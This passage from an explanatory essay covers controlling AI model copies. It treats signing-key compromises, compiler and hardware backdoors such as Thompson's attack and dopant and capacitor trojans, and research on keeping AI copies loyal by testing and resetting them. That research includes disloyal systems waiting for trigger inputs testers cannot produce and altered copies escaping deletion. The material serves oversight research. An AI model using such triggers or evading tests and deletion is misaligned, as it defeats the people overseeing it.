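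DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July, revoked the false certificates it found, and told neither the public nor the browser makers. It missed the Google certificate. Someone then used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. Most browsers accepted it because the signature was genuine. In late August an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser saw a warning and asked about it in a Google forum. The warning appeared because Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it.

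The intruder had tampered with logs on the compromised servers, so nobody could be sure they had found every false certificate. Browser makers therefore had to reject everything DigiNotar had signed, including certificates for Dutch government services. The government took over the company's operations, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month of the discovery.

In 2023 a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, forged login tokens, which are signed statements that a user has already logged in. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. A separate flaw made Microsoft's email service also accept tokens signed with that key for company and government accounts. The group entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce, according to the US Cyber Safety Review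 Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

The State Department detected the forgeries in June 2023 because it paid for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to email. Microsoft's systems had not detected them. Microsoft then stopped accepting the key, which it could do within days and without updating its customers' devices because its own servers checked the tokens. By the time of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

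The key should have been retired by then. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. The old key stayed valid for two extra years because Microsoft feared breaking its service.

In both cases the signature was mathematically valid, so it passed the check, and separate information about what should have happened revealed the intruders. If an intruder got an altered model onto the list of permitted weights, every chip would load it without an error. A public log like Sigstore's would expose the signatures, but a copy authority would also need an independent record of its decisions to compare them with. Recovery would be more like DigiNotar's than Microsoft's, because the checks would run on millions of separate chips.

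### Factoring records and undisclosed weaknesses

Someone could also obtain a signing key without stealing it, by calculating it from the public key. The root key uses RSA, whose security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly known to have been factored was 829 bits long. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition then factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin coding agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude 16 days later.

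The agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines. They made a known method cheaper to run rather than finding a new one. Weis said many organizations with data centers full of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys.

The root key has 2,048 bits, which is much harder than twice as hard. For a number *N*, the work that the best published method needs grows roughly as

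exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit one. If attackers' computing power doubled every year and nothing else changed, they would need 35 years to go from factoring 896-bit numbers to factoring 2,048-bit ones. IANA assumes in its policy that a root key will be in use for about five years, although the last one was used for eight.

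The estimate fails if someone finds a better method. AI is now good enough at mathematics to make this a practical concern. Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they discovered. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), they wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, and saw no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause such research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), but the statement announced no pause.

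The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Meanwhile, chip designers have to choose algorithms for hardware that will run for a decade or more, even though some of the relevant findings are secret.

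### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer would break both RSA and the elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA. NIST published standards for two replacements in 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. They take up more space:

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
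| RSA with 2,048 bits | about 256 bytes | 256 bytes | No |
| ECDSA, P-256 curve | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | No |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | Yes, as far as anyone has published |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Yes, as far as anyone has published |

DNS operators try to keep answers below about 1,232 bytes so that networks do not have to split them, and a single ML-DSA signature is longer than that. The next root key will therefore not use a post-quantum algorithm such as ML-DSA. Domain Brief reports that ICANN plans to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarizes 12 public comments on the plan, which ranged from broad support to technical objections.

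Signatures on weights don't have this problem, since even an 8-kilobyte signature is negligible beside a 1-terabyte model. Signature size matters little for firmware too. The National Security Agency's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2022) calls for national security systems to use only quantum-resistant schemes for signing firmware by 2030. Some of the schemes it lists have a fixed supply of one-time keys. The signer must never use the same key twice, or an attacker may be able to forge signatures, much as Sony exposed its key by repeating a random number.

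Hash-based signatures also don't allow the simple addition that the threshold example relied on. Members of a quorum could each attach a separate signature instead. Five SLH-DSA signatures take up about 39 kilobytes, and a chip could check them before loading a model.

Once a signature scheme is broken, its old signatures no longer prove anything, because nobody can tell them from new forgeries. An authority that wants to prove decades later which weights were the original master version must re-sign the record with a newer scheme before the old one is broken.

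### Fixed keys and replaceable keys

If a chip's public key is stored in read-only memory, an intruder can't replace it. But if the signature algorithm is broken, anyone who can calculate the secret key can authorize weights on every chip with that public key. The key's owner can't make the chips reject it, because the code that accepts it can't be changed either. The only remedy is to replace the chips, but an attacker will prefer to keep using the old ones.

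A replaceable key avoids this problem but gives copy authority to whoever may replace it. The DNS procedure lets the holder of the current key appoint its successor, so a thief who had the key could appoint one too. The 30-day wait gives some protection, because the thief would have to keep showing the false successor to a resolver for the whole period, and a single genuine list of keys without it restarts the wait. But an honest operator who needs to install a new key in an emergency also has to wait. A chip could reasonably accept the removal of a key at once but wait before accepting a new one.

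Designers could also fix several keys in the chip and use them only to change the key that signs weights. Suppose there are six, two for each of three unrelated algorithms, and a change needs signatures from any four. If one algorithm is broken, an attacker can forge only two signatures, and the holders of the other four keys can still make changes. If two are broken, the attacker can forge the four signatures needed. Any four holders can also agree to change the signing key on every chip, so this arrangement protects better against broken algorithms than against dishonest holders.

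The supplier of the software that checks signatures has the same power, without being on any list of key holders. ICANN changed the root key, but ASUS determined which key its routers trusted. IANA notes that software vendors often distribute the root's public key in their regular updates, so a vendor could distribute a different key. An accelerator's maker could also substitute a key, through signed firmware if the key was set in firmware, or through the chip's design if it was not.

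## Thompson's compiler and altered chips: whether the makers can be checked

A company that supplies a chip maker's tools might also be able to replace the key that authorizes weights, without the maker's knowledge. To detect a substitution by either company, a buyer has to compare the finished product with the reviewed design. Software engineers have a good method for this, but the method for inspecting chips is slower and destroys every chip examined.

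### A back door with no trace in the source

Programmers write human-readable source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions the computer runs. A compiler is also a program, and an existing compiler normally translates the source code of the next version. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Unix pioneer Ken Thompson explained how this lets a back door survive after its source code is gone.

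The attack works because a compiler's binary can contain information that is no longer in its source code. In Thompson's harmless example, programmers want the compiler to accept "\v" as a symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write 11 in the compiler's source and compile it. The new binary accepts "\v", so they can replace 11 with "\v" in the source. The number 11 is then no longer in the source, but each new binary gets it from the binary that compiled it.

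Thompson planted a back door in the same way:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognized the source of Unix's login program. Whenever the compiler translated that program, it added a second password that Thompson knew, which worked for every account.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added code that recognized the compiler's own source. When the compiler translated a new version of itself, it inserted both pieces of code into the result. The second piece has to reproduce itself, which is a standard programming puzzle.
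3. Thompson compiled this source once and installed the binary as the official compiler.
4. Thompson then deleted both pieces from the source. The installed binary put them back every time someone compiled a new compiler.

Reading the source of either program would not reveal the attack, and recompiling them would not remove it. Thompson had read of the idea in an Air Force review of the Multics operating system and tried it on a group at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that the group never detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, the tool that displays a binary's instructions, to hide the back door. According to the notes in *Trusting Trust*, however, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a small bug in the back door.

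In a system that controls AI copies, the obvious target would be the program that checks signatures on weights. A corrupted compiler could make it accept one extra key. Reproducible builds, which confidential inference relies on, would not expose this if every party used the same corrupted compiler, because they would all get the same corrupted file.

### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

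Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect the attack in 1998, and David A. Wheeler developed it into a method called diverse double-compiling. Suppose that *A* is the binary of the suspect compiler, *s* is its published source code, and *T* is a compiler from somewhere else. The check has four steps:

1. Compile *s* with *A*. The result should be identical to *A*. A corrupted compiler also passes this test, but it confirms that the build is repeatable.
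2. Compile *s* with *T*. Call the result *B₁*.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B₁*. Call the result *B₂*.
4. Compare *B₂* with *A*, bit by bit.

*B₁* will normally differ from *A*, because different compilers choose different machine instructions. But if *T* translated correctly, *B₁* behaves as *s* specifies, and so does *A* if it has not been tampered with. In that case *B₂* must equal *A*, because two compilers with the same behaviour turn the same source into the same binary. If *A* contains Thompson's code, *B₁* still does not, because *T* would not have inserted it. *B₂* is then clean too, so it does not match *A*.

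Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), formally proves that, under stated assumptions, a match means the binary corresponds to the source. It also extends the method to compilers built by a different compiler. Wheeler demonstrated it on a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

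Someone still has to read the source after a match, because the source itself may be harmful. A mismatch can occur without an attack, since a compiler that writes the current time into its output will produce a different file on every run.

The second compiler can be slow, because people use it only for the check. Wheeler even allows it to be malicious, as long as that does not affect the result of the check. Suppose that two rival governments have each corrupted one compiler, and each back door recognizes only its own compiler's source. *T* then translates *s* correctly, and the check reveals the back door in *A*. Swapping the compilers' roles reveals the one in *T*. The method fails if one attacker has put code that recognizes *s* into both compilers, or has corrupted the operating system on which the check runs.

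An attacker therefore has to corrupt every compiler that a checker might choose. Wheeler warns that one well-resourced group could corrupt several popular compilers and include many different triggers, so that some survive when programmers rewrite the code. But anyone can repeat the check with another compiler, and one uncorrupted compiler is enough to expose the mismatch.

### Starting from a program small enough to read

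Another approach is to stop depending on inherited binaries. In 2023 the GNU Guix project, which distributes free software, showed that it could build its packages starting from hex0, a 357-byte program that only converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. A person can check all 357 bytes by hand against a table of the processor's instructions.

Programmers use hex0 to build a slightly more capable version, then an assembler, then a very simple C compiler. Each program's source is readable, and a tool built earlier in the chain translates it. After many more steps, they build an old version of GCC and then a modern one. The chain never uses a compiler binary made elsewhere, so a back door like Thompson's can't be passed on through one.

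The chain is long, and people have to read all of its source. It also runs on an existing operating system and processor. A corrupted version of either could recognize one of the early compilers and alter it as it loads. Thompson argued in 1984 that such bugs become harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-installed one in a processor's microcode (its built-in low-level instructions) would be "almost impossible to detect".

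### Changing transistors without moving a wire

A hardware trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip during design or manufacture. Most chip companies send a layout file, which specifies the shape of every layer, to another company's factory. The factory, or anyone who can access the file on the way, could alter it. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that every known hardware trojan came from academic research, and presented one that was unusually hard to see.

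Researchers have shown how to alter a chip by changing only its dopants, the atoms that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. An inverter, one of the simplest circuits, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. One of its transistors can connect the output to the power supply, and another can connect it to ground. Swapping the type of dopant in certain places leaves the first connection permanently on and the second permanently off, so the inverter outputs 1 whatever its input. The change adds no transistors and leaves every wire in place.

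Becker and colleagues applied this to a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In simplified form, it produces each number as

r = AES(K, c)

where AES is a standard cipher, and *K* and *c* are secret 128-bit values that keep changing. The altered dopants fixed all 128 bits of *K* and 96 bits of *c*. Only 32 bits remained unpredictable, so anyone who knew the fixed bits had about 4.3 billion possibilities to try instead of 2^128. At an illustrative billion guesses per second, that takes less than five seconds. If a key service used this chip to create a 128-bit key for encrypting weights, the attacker could decrypt them without forging an attestation.

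Three kinds of test missed the change. The generator's numbers passed NIST's statistical tests because AES output looks random even when the inputs are similar. Ordinary optical inspection would show nothing because the wires and transistor outlines matched the design. At power-up, the generator also processes a known input and compares a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. The extended version by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) explains how to pass this self-test too. About one in 4.3 billion choices of the fixed bits gives the right checksum by chance, and an attacker can find one by simulation before manufacture. The self-test would still catch ordinary defects, so its results would not look suspicious.

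In a second design, Becker and colleagues left the circuit's logic unchanged but made its power consumption depend on secret data. The circuit's outputs were all correct, so testing them could not reveal the change, but in simulations someone who measured the power consumption could recover the secret key.

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon on a test chip. The dopants affect how much charge builds up under the beam, which changes the brightness of the image. A year earlier, Becker and colleagues had assumed that inspectors could not practically see dopants across a large chip. Inspectors first have to strip the chip down to the layer where the wires meet the transistors, and may need up to 16 times as many images as for a layer of metal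 wiring. They can therefore find the trojan only if they pay for a much more detailed inspection.

### A capacitor that waits for the attacker

A trojan that is always active may be caught in testing, so attackers prefer one that waits for a trigger. If the trigger were a particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need up to 585 years to find it. But an ordinary digital trigger needs many logic gates, which take up space and use power.

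Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, replaced the digital trigger with a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a small capacitor takes in charge and shares it with a larger one. The larger capacitor's voltage rises by

ΔV = C₁ × (V_supply − V) / (C₁ + C₂)

where *C₁* and *C₂* are the sizes of the small and large capacitors and *V* is the larger one's present voltage. Suppose that *C₁* is a tenth of the total, the supply is 1 volt, and the trojan acts at 0.5 volts. Ignoring leakage, the voltage after *N* switches is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which passes 0.5 on the seventh. But charge leaks away continuously, so if the wire switches only occasionally, the voltage stays near zero.

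The researchers chose a wire that rarely switches in normal software, but that a program can switch rapidly by repeating unusual instructions. When this switching filled the capacitor, the circuit changed the bit that records whether the running program has full control of the processor. They had the processor made with a 65-nanometre process and tested ten chips between −25°C and 100°C. The attack worked on all ten, starting from a program with no special permissions.

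Five benchmark programs never set off the trojan. Its trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the chip drew about 16,000 to 24,000 microwatts when running those programs. It delayed one signal by about a picosecond in a clock cycle of about 4,000 picoseconds. Simulating the design could not expose the trojan because the reviewed design did not contain it, and normal digital simulation does not model stored charge anyway. The analog trigger could be as small as one logic cell, while a digital version with a similar counter took 91.

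A similar circuit in an accelerator could set the bit that records whether a signature is valid. An operator who knew the trigger could then load an altered model on a chip that had passed every functional test. Yang and colleagues also point out that attackers could tune the circuit to work only on some chips or at some temperatures, which would make testers even less likely to trigger it.

### Comparing real chips with their design files

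In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues reported the best public test of inspection, which examined four real chips, each from a different manufacturing generation. They already had the chips and could not build trojans into them, so they altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Comparing a chip with its design file should reveal the same differences whichever of the two was altered.

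A chip's logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. One team made ten changes to each design file without telling a second team where they were. At four of these places, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, and at the other six it had a different cell from the one in the file. The second team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope, which took 23 to 53 hours per chip. Software then took 2 to 5 hours to compare every cell with the file.

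The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with about 500 false alarms. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the newest chip, made with a 28-nanometre process.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images. Instead of comparing whole pictures, their software compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. It averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then checked whether each cell on the chip fitted another type better than the one in the file. It found all 24 replaced cells:

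| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found, 2023 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
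| False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method produced far fewer false alarms on two chips and slightly more on a third. On the 65-nanometre chip, it mistook bright spots in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods because the two methods fail for different reasons.

An A2 trigger sits in space that the design file shows as empty, so this kind of inspection has a good chance of finding it, even though electrical tests missed it. Replacing one cell with another is harder to detect, and the 2023 team had chosen its replacements at random. Dorschel and colleagues asked what a careful attacker would choose. In the 28-nanometre library they found five pairs of cells that do different things but have identical patterns of vias. Most pairs consisted of an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged, so swapping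 the two reverses a signal.

To show what such a swap could do, they designed a back door for Ibex, an open-source processor. Replacing two cells made the 28-nanometre version treat every program as if it had full control. They did not manufacture it. Because the back door had no trigger, a test that tried a forbidden operation would have exposed it at once, but comparing vias in those images could not have revealed it at any resolution.

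Designers can prevent this particular attack by not using the nine types of cell in those pairs. Avoiding them increased the processor's area by only 0.013% and its power consumption by only 0.022%. An attacker can still insert one of these cells, but it will look different from every cell in the design. Designers can also try to leave attackers less room. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025), four teams with 23 designers in total repaired weaknesses in sample layouts while three experts kept attacking the layouts.

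It is unclear how well inspection works on leading AI chips. They are made with processes several generations newer than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues expect different cells to look even more alike as features shrink. The 28-nanometre test covered 0.96 square millimetres in 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about three and a half years to cover an H100's 814 square millimetres, and smaller features would require more detailed images. At the reanalysis's false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 62,000 false alarms for people to check.

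More microscopes and better software could reduce both burdens. Ruhr University Bochum suggested in 2023 that machine learning could find the three missed changes, though Dorschel and colleagues found them with conventional statistics on a laptop. Other researchers have trained neural networks to recognize cells and vias. One group that Dorschel and colleagues cite built protected sample cells into the chip to give the software examples of unaltered cells without a separate reference chip.

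### What an inspector has to rely on

Every comparison needs a design file that the attacker has not changed. Both studies of the four chips assumed that the original design was trustworthy. If a dishonest designer puts a back door in the file, the chip will match it. The tools that turn a designer's description into a layout are compilers for circuits, so they raise Thompson's problem again: they could insert a trojan that no engineer wrote. A second set of tools would not produce an identical layout from the same design, so a bit-by-bit comparison is useless. Designers can instead use programs from a different supplier that can prove two circuits logically equivalent.

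Inspectors also need to be able to trust their instruments. Thompson's altered disassembler hid the back door from anyone who examined the binary, and an altered microscope could hide a change to a chip by replacing part of the image with a picture of the expected cells. Inspectors can guard against this by repeating the inspection in another laboratory with different equipment.

Tests of power consumption and timing usually need a reference chip that is known to be clean. If the reference chip came from the same factory, it may contain the same trojan, and the two chips will match. Becker and colleagues point out that these tests also typically miss trojans smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design.

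Finally, the inspectors themselves need to choose which chips to examine, because they check only a sample and assume that the rest are the same. Detailed imaging usually destroys a chip, so nobody can run a model on the one they have verified. X-rays can produce detailed images without damage, but so far only with a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared light is easier to use but shows less detail.

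The number of chips inspectors need to examine depends on how the attacker works. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask and reuses that mask for a whole production run. If the trojan is in the mask, every chip in the run has it, and inspecting one is enough. An attacker who pays for a second set of masks can alter only a few chips. If 1% of a large batch are altered, inspectors have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. If each chip takes one microscope three and a half years, inspecting 300 would keep 1,000 microscopes busy for about a year. The factory also must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will take, or it could supply clean ones.

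### Independence in place of trust

All these methods let a buyer stop trusting the maker completely, but only by assuming that something else is independent of whoever corrupted the product:

| Method | What has to be independent | What happens if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling | The second compiler and the computer that runs the check | Both compilers insert the same back door, and the files match |
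| Building up from a tiny program | The operating system and processor | They alter an early compiler, and every later one inherits the change |
| Comparing images with a design file | The file, the microscope and the choice of chips | The trojan is in the file, missing from the images or absent from the sample |
| Comparing power or timing | The reference chip | Both chips contain the same trojan, and the measurements match |

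Voting among processors from rival factories also depends on the assumption that the independent element does not share the corruption of the compiler or chip being checked. This is a much weaker assumption than trusting the maker, because the independent element can have other faults. For example, a compiler can be slow or a laboratory hostile and still serve as a check.

The checks cannot confirm that the two compilers are independent, since two clean compilers match and so do two that share a back door. Evidence for independence has to come from the history of the tools, such as who made them, with what, and when. Wheeler's dissertation lists differences in time as one way to make a second compiler more independent. A compiler archived before an attacker began work cannot contain a back door written for a later target, and the same is true of an old processor. Both will be slow, but that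 matters little for a check run once per version. A society with no outside inspector could keep such machines, as long as it acquired them before the possible corruption began and could show that nobody had replaced them since.

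## Shulman's superorganisms and AGI lock-in: copies kept loyal by testing and resetting

Two texts on populations of copied minds focus on keeping the copies loyal, whereas checks on compilers and chips are meant to catch dishonest makers. If every copy is loyal, none will want to start unauthorized copies or help anyone else do so.

### Copies that accept deletion

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers emulations, software models of human brains that could do almost any mental work a person can. As with an AI model, anyone with an emulation's file could start more copies. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

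Such a group would have an economic advantage because it could save a worker's state at peak productivity, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman suggests this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Members might accept deletion because they regard a nearly identical copy's survival as their own, or because they care more about a cause than about themselves.

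The same procedure could produce copies with known loyalties. The group would put copies of one saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, and observe their software directly. Because all copies start the same, the results also apply to copies that weren't tested. Experience might later change a copy's values, so members would agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time, and fresh copies would replace them.

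Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance per day of a lasting change in its values. Without resets, 97% of the copies would have changed after ten years. With weekly resets, about 0.35% would have changed values at any time, or 3,500 in a population of a million.

Loyal copies could also limit their own numbers. Suppose each of *N* copies of a trained emulation can earn 10 − *N*/1,000 dollars an hour, and hardware costs $2 an hour per copy. The group makes the most profit with 4,000 copies, which earn $6 an hour each and $16,000 an hour in total after costs. One more copy would earn about $4 an hour after costs, but it would lower the wages of the other 4,000 by a tenth of a cent each, costing them $4 in total, so the group would gain nothing. A selfish copy that could keep the new copy's earnings would still make it. If every copy did this, the number would rise to 8,000 and the profit would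 disappear.

Patents and copyright could in principle prevent this, but Shulman expects emulations to be more tempting to pirate than any software today. A superorganism could avoid making the extra copies without legal enforcement, because its members would not want to make them.

### Monitoring teams from rival lineages

A loyal group does not solve the problem for its neighbours, who may distrust its aims. Shulman imagines two rival states, each governed by copies from a different lineage, that want to enforce a treaty restricting dangerous technology. They could send joint monitoring teams into both territories:

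1. Each lineage contributes copies to every team, so neither has to rely on the other's inspectors.
2. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. All of them can inspect what comes in from cameras and other sensors.
3. The team observes and tests the population for violations. Each member has an independent way to alert the outside world, so the others cannot suppress a report.
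4. Messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide secrets in them.
5. The monitors regularly return to their saved states and forget what they have seen.

The last two rules work together. If a monitor could send only one yes-or-no message a day, leaking a gigabyte would take about 22 million years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 256 days. Daily resets would make leaking the key harder, because the monitor would have to find it again each day.

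The economist Robin Hanson, who disagrees with Shulman about superorganisms, describes similar inspectors in *The Age of Em* (2016). Short-lived police copies would study private information and report only violations of the law.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) developed the idea further in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggesting that two parties could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, and make it understandable to both. They point out that this fails if one party can hide a flaw that the other cannot detect. Alternatively, the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled one could inspect it, but then the less skilled party must be able to build a good enough bot.

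### An institution that tests its own members

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply testing and resets to AI systems of roughly human ability. They argue that an institution that already had uncontested military and economic power could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more, though they don't claim that this is likely or desirable. They also note that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and might do so for AIs.

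Digital error correction can protect calculations as well as stored files. The institution could run each part of a calculation on several machines and pass on the most common result. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But error correction does not stop an AI's values from changing as it correctly processes what it learns, because its goals may be spread across many habits of thought or depend on concepts whose meaning shifts.

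Finnveden and colleagues would therefore give more control to systems that have changed little since their last tests:

- When it is unclear what the goals require, the institution starts fresh copies of a stored original mind and asks them to judge. It gives them the evidence in different orders, to reveal whether the order affects the verdict.
- Workers whose jobs need little long-term memory often return to a tested state.
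- Researchers need to accumulate experience, so copies that have spent much less time on the subject supervise them and must approve each new insight or design.
- Before many copies learn an important new fact or skill, a few learn it first, and testers check whether their goals have changed.

Majority votes among copies with slightly different backgrounds can remove random drift. If five copies each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. Voting doesn't help if an argument misleads all the copies in the same way. The institution could respond by keeping its systems away from such arguments, and in the extreme case by halting progress in philosophy and technology.

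This is partly why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about millions of years of stability on Earth, which would be compatible with complete stagnation. They think the arguments about preserving information and resisting outside threats are solid, but they are less certain about keeping the AIs loyal, because they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

To deal with outsiders, the institution could, if necessary, assign a loyal AI to watch each person or AI it does not trust. The watcher might not understand what a much more capable AI was doing, so the institution might have to ban AIs better than its own. Enforcing that ban would take more than loyal copies, because the institution would also have to find out what other people's computers are running or control which models those computers accept.

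### Inputs that testers cannot produce

Testers who are at least as capable as the system under test can notice any clue that would reveal the test, so they can design situations that the system cannot distinguish from real ones. Hanson expects emulations to be especially loyal in unusual situations, because they would suspect they were in a simulation. To test more capable successors, the institution could make each new system only slightly more capable than the last and use several testers for each.

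Such testing fails if a disloyal system can recognize an input that no tester could have made. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of factoring a large number into its two prime factors. For a small example, suppose a system behaves loyally until someone shows it the two factors of 8,633. It can check the answer, 89 and 97, with a single multiplication. If the number had 2,048 bits, far more than any number of this kind that has been publicly factored, testers could not find the factors. But an attacker who made the number by multiplying two primes would already know them. A message signed with the attacker's secret key could serve the same purpose.

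Long histories are also hard to fake. If tests never simulate more than a year of events, a system could pass every test and still misbehave once it had experienced ten years.

One remedy is to supervise the system whenever it receives an input that testers could not have produced. Another is to examine its internal computations. An examiner might find the system working out whether it was being tested, or might directly change its beliefs to see what it would do if it were sure it was not being tested. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a patient institution could develop sufficiently transparent AI, but they are significantly uncertain.

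Shulman later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that it would currently be very difficult to confirm the loyalties of an AI supplied by another company or country. A supplier could train a model to behave normally until it received a secret code word. Sharing source code would help but would not prove the AI's loyalty, because people have deliberately hidden vulnerabilities in open-source software. Even records of every code change and team meeting might not be enough.

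Other researchers have studied who might exploit such loyalties. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) discusses how a small group could use AI to seize a country and keep power permanently. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson proposes remedies that include distributing control of military AI and protecting the integrity of AI systems. Both would limit the damage from a disloyal system that had passed its tests.

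### Hanson's objections

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) doubted that sharing values on a large scale would be worth the effort. The parts of a single brain or the members of a small team share values closely, but the members of a species or a nation do so much less. Minds with identical values can still coordinate badly, and values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. As copies adapt to different work, their values may change, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

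Hanson also argued that drawing all copies from one central version would greatly reduce innovation. If one copy learns medicine and another learns engineering, it may be hard to merge what they have learned. A version chosen for its average performance may be worse at each job than a specialist.

Finally, Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits with less effort. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end its life when it could no longer pay for hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to keep other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, so applying the same rules within a lineage would take little extra effort.

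*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers the objection about cost by arguing that an institution with no serious rivals can tolerate slow workers and expensive tests. This does not help Shulman's earlier argument that superorganisms would win in open competition, where slow work and expensive testing would be disadvantages. To allow innovation, the institution could give a trusted copy the smallest change that provides a new skill and then test the result. This would allow specialists, but each would be another version to approve.

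Property rights are a weaker answer to excess copying, because a contract can protect a mind from theft and still leave its owner free to make a billion copies. Hanson expects emulations to multiply until most wages fall to within about a factor of four of hardware costs. Strong global regulation could prevent this, but Hanson notes that it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) presents the argument that very capable AIs would want property rights because such rights are a stable and useful way to coordinate. A rule against unauthorized copying would still need enforcement on machines that other people own. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including private computers.

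### What signed weights would add

Shulman's scheme for restraint within a superorganism uses no special hardware, and the joint monitors have only the program that surrounds them. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on loyal AIs to do the institution's essential work, not on chips that check weights. In both cases, signing the weights could help ensure that only copies that passed the tests run.

Testing a few copies can show how a million others will behave only if all of them started from the same file. A chip that compares the file's hash with a signed list can confirm this each time a copy starts. Resets need the same check, because restoring a saved state that someone had altered would do harm. The check would also have to cover any notes or memories a copy loads, because these can change its behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

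Hardware could also enforce deletion. Members of a superorganism consent to deletion while they are loyal, but a copy whose values have changed may no longer want to die. In the earlier example, about 1,000 of the million copies change each day. If one in 10,000 of those escaped deletion, one would escape every ten days on average, and each escaped copy could multiply. With a short lease on the decryption key, the loader would erase the copy when the lease expired, whether or not the copy still consented.

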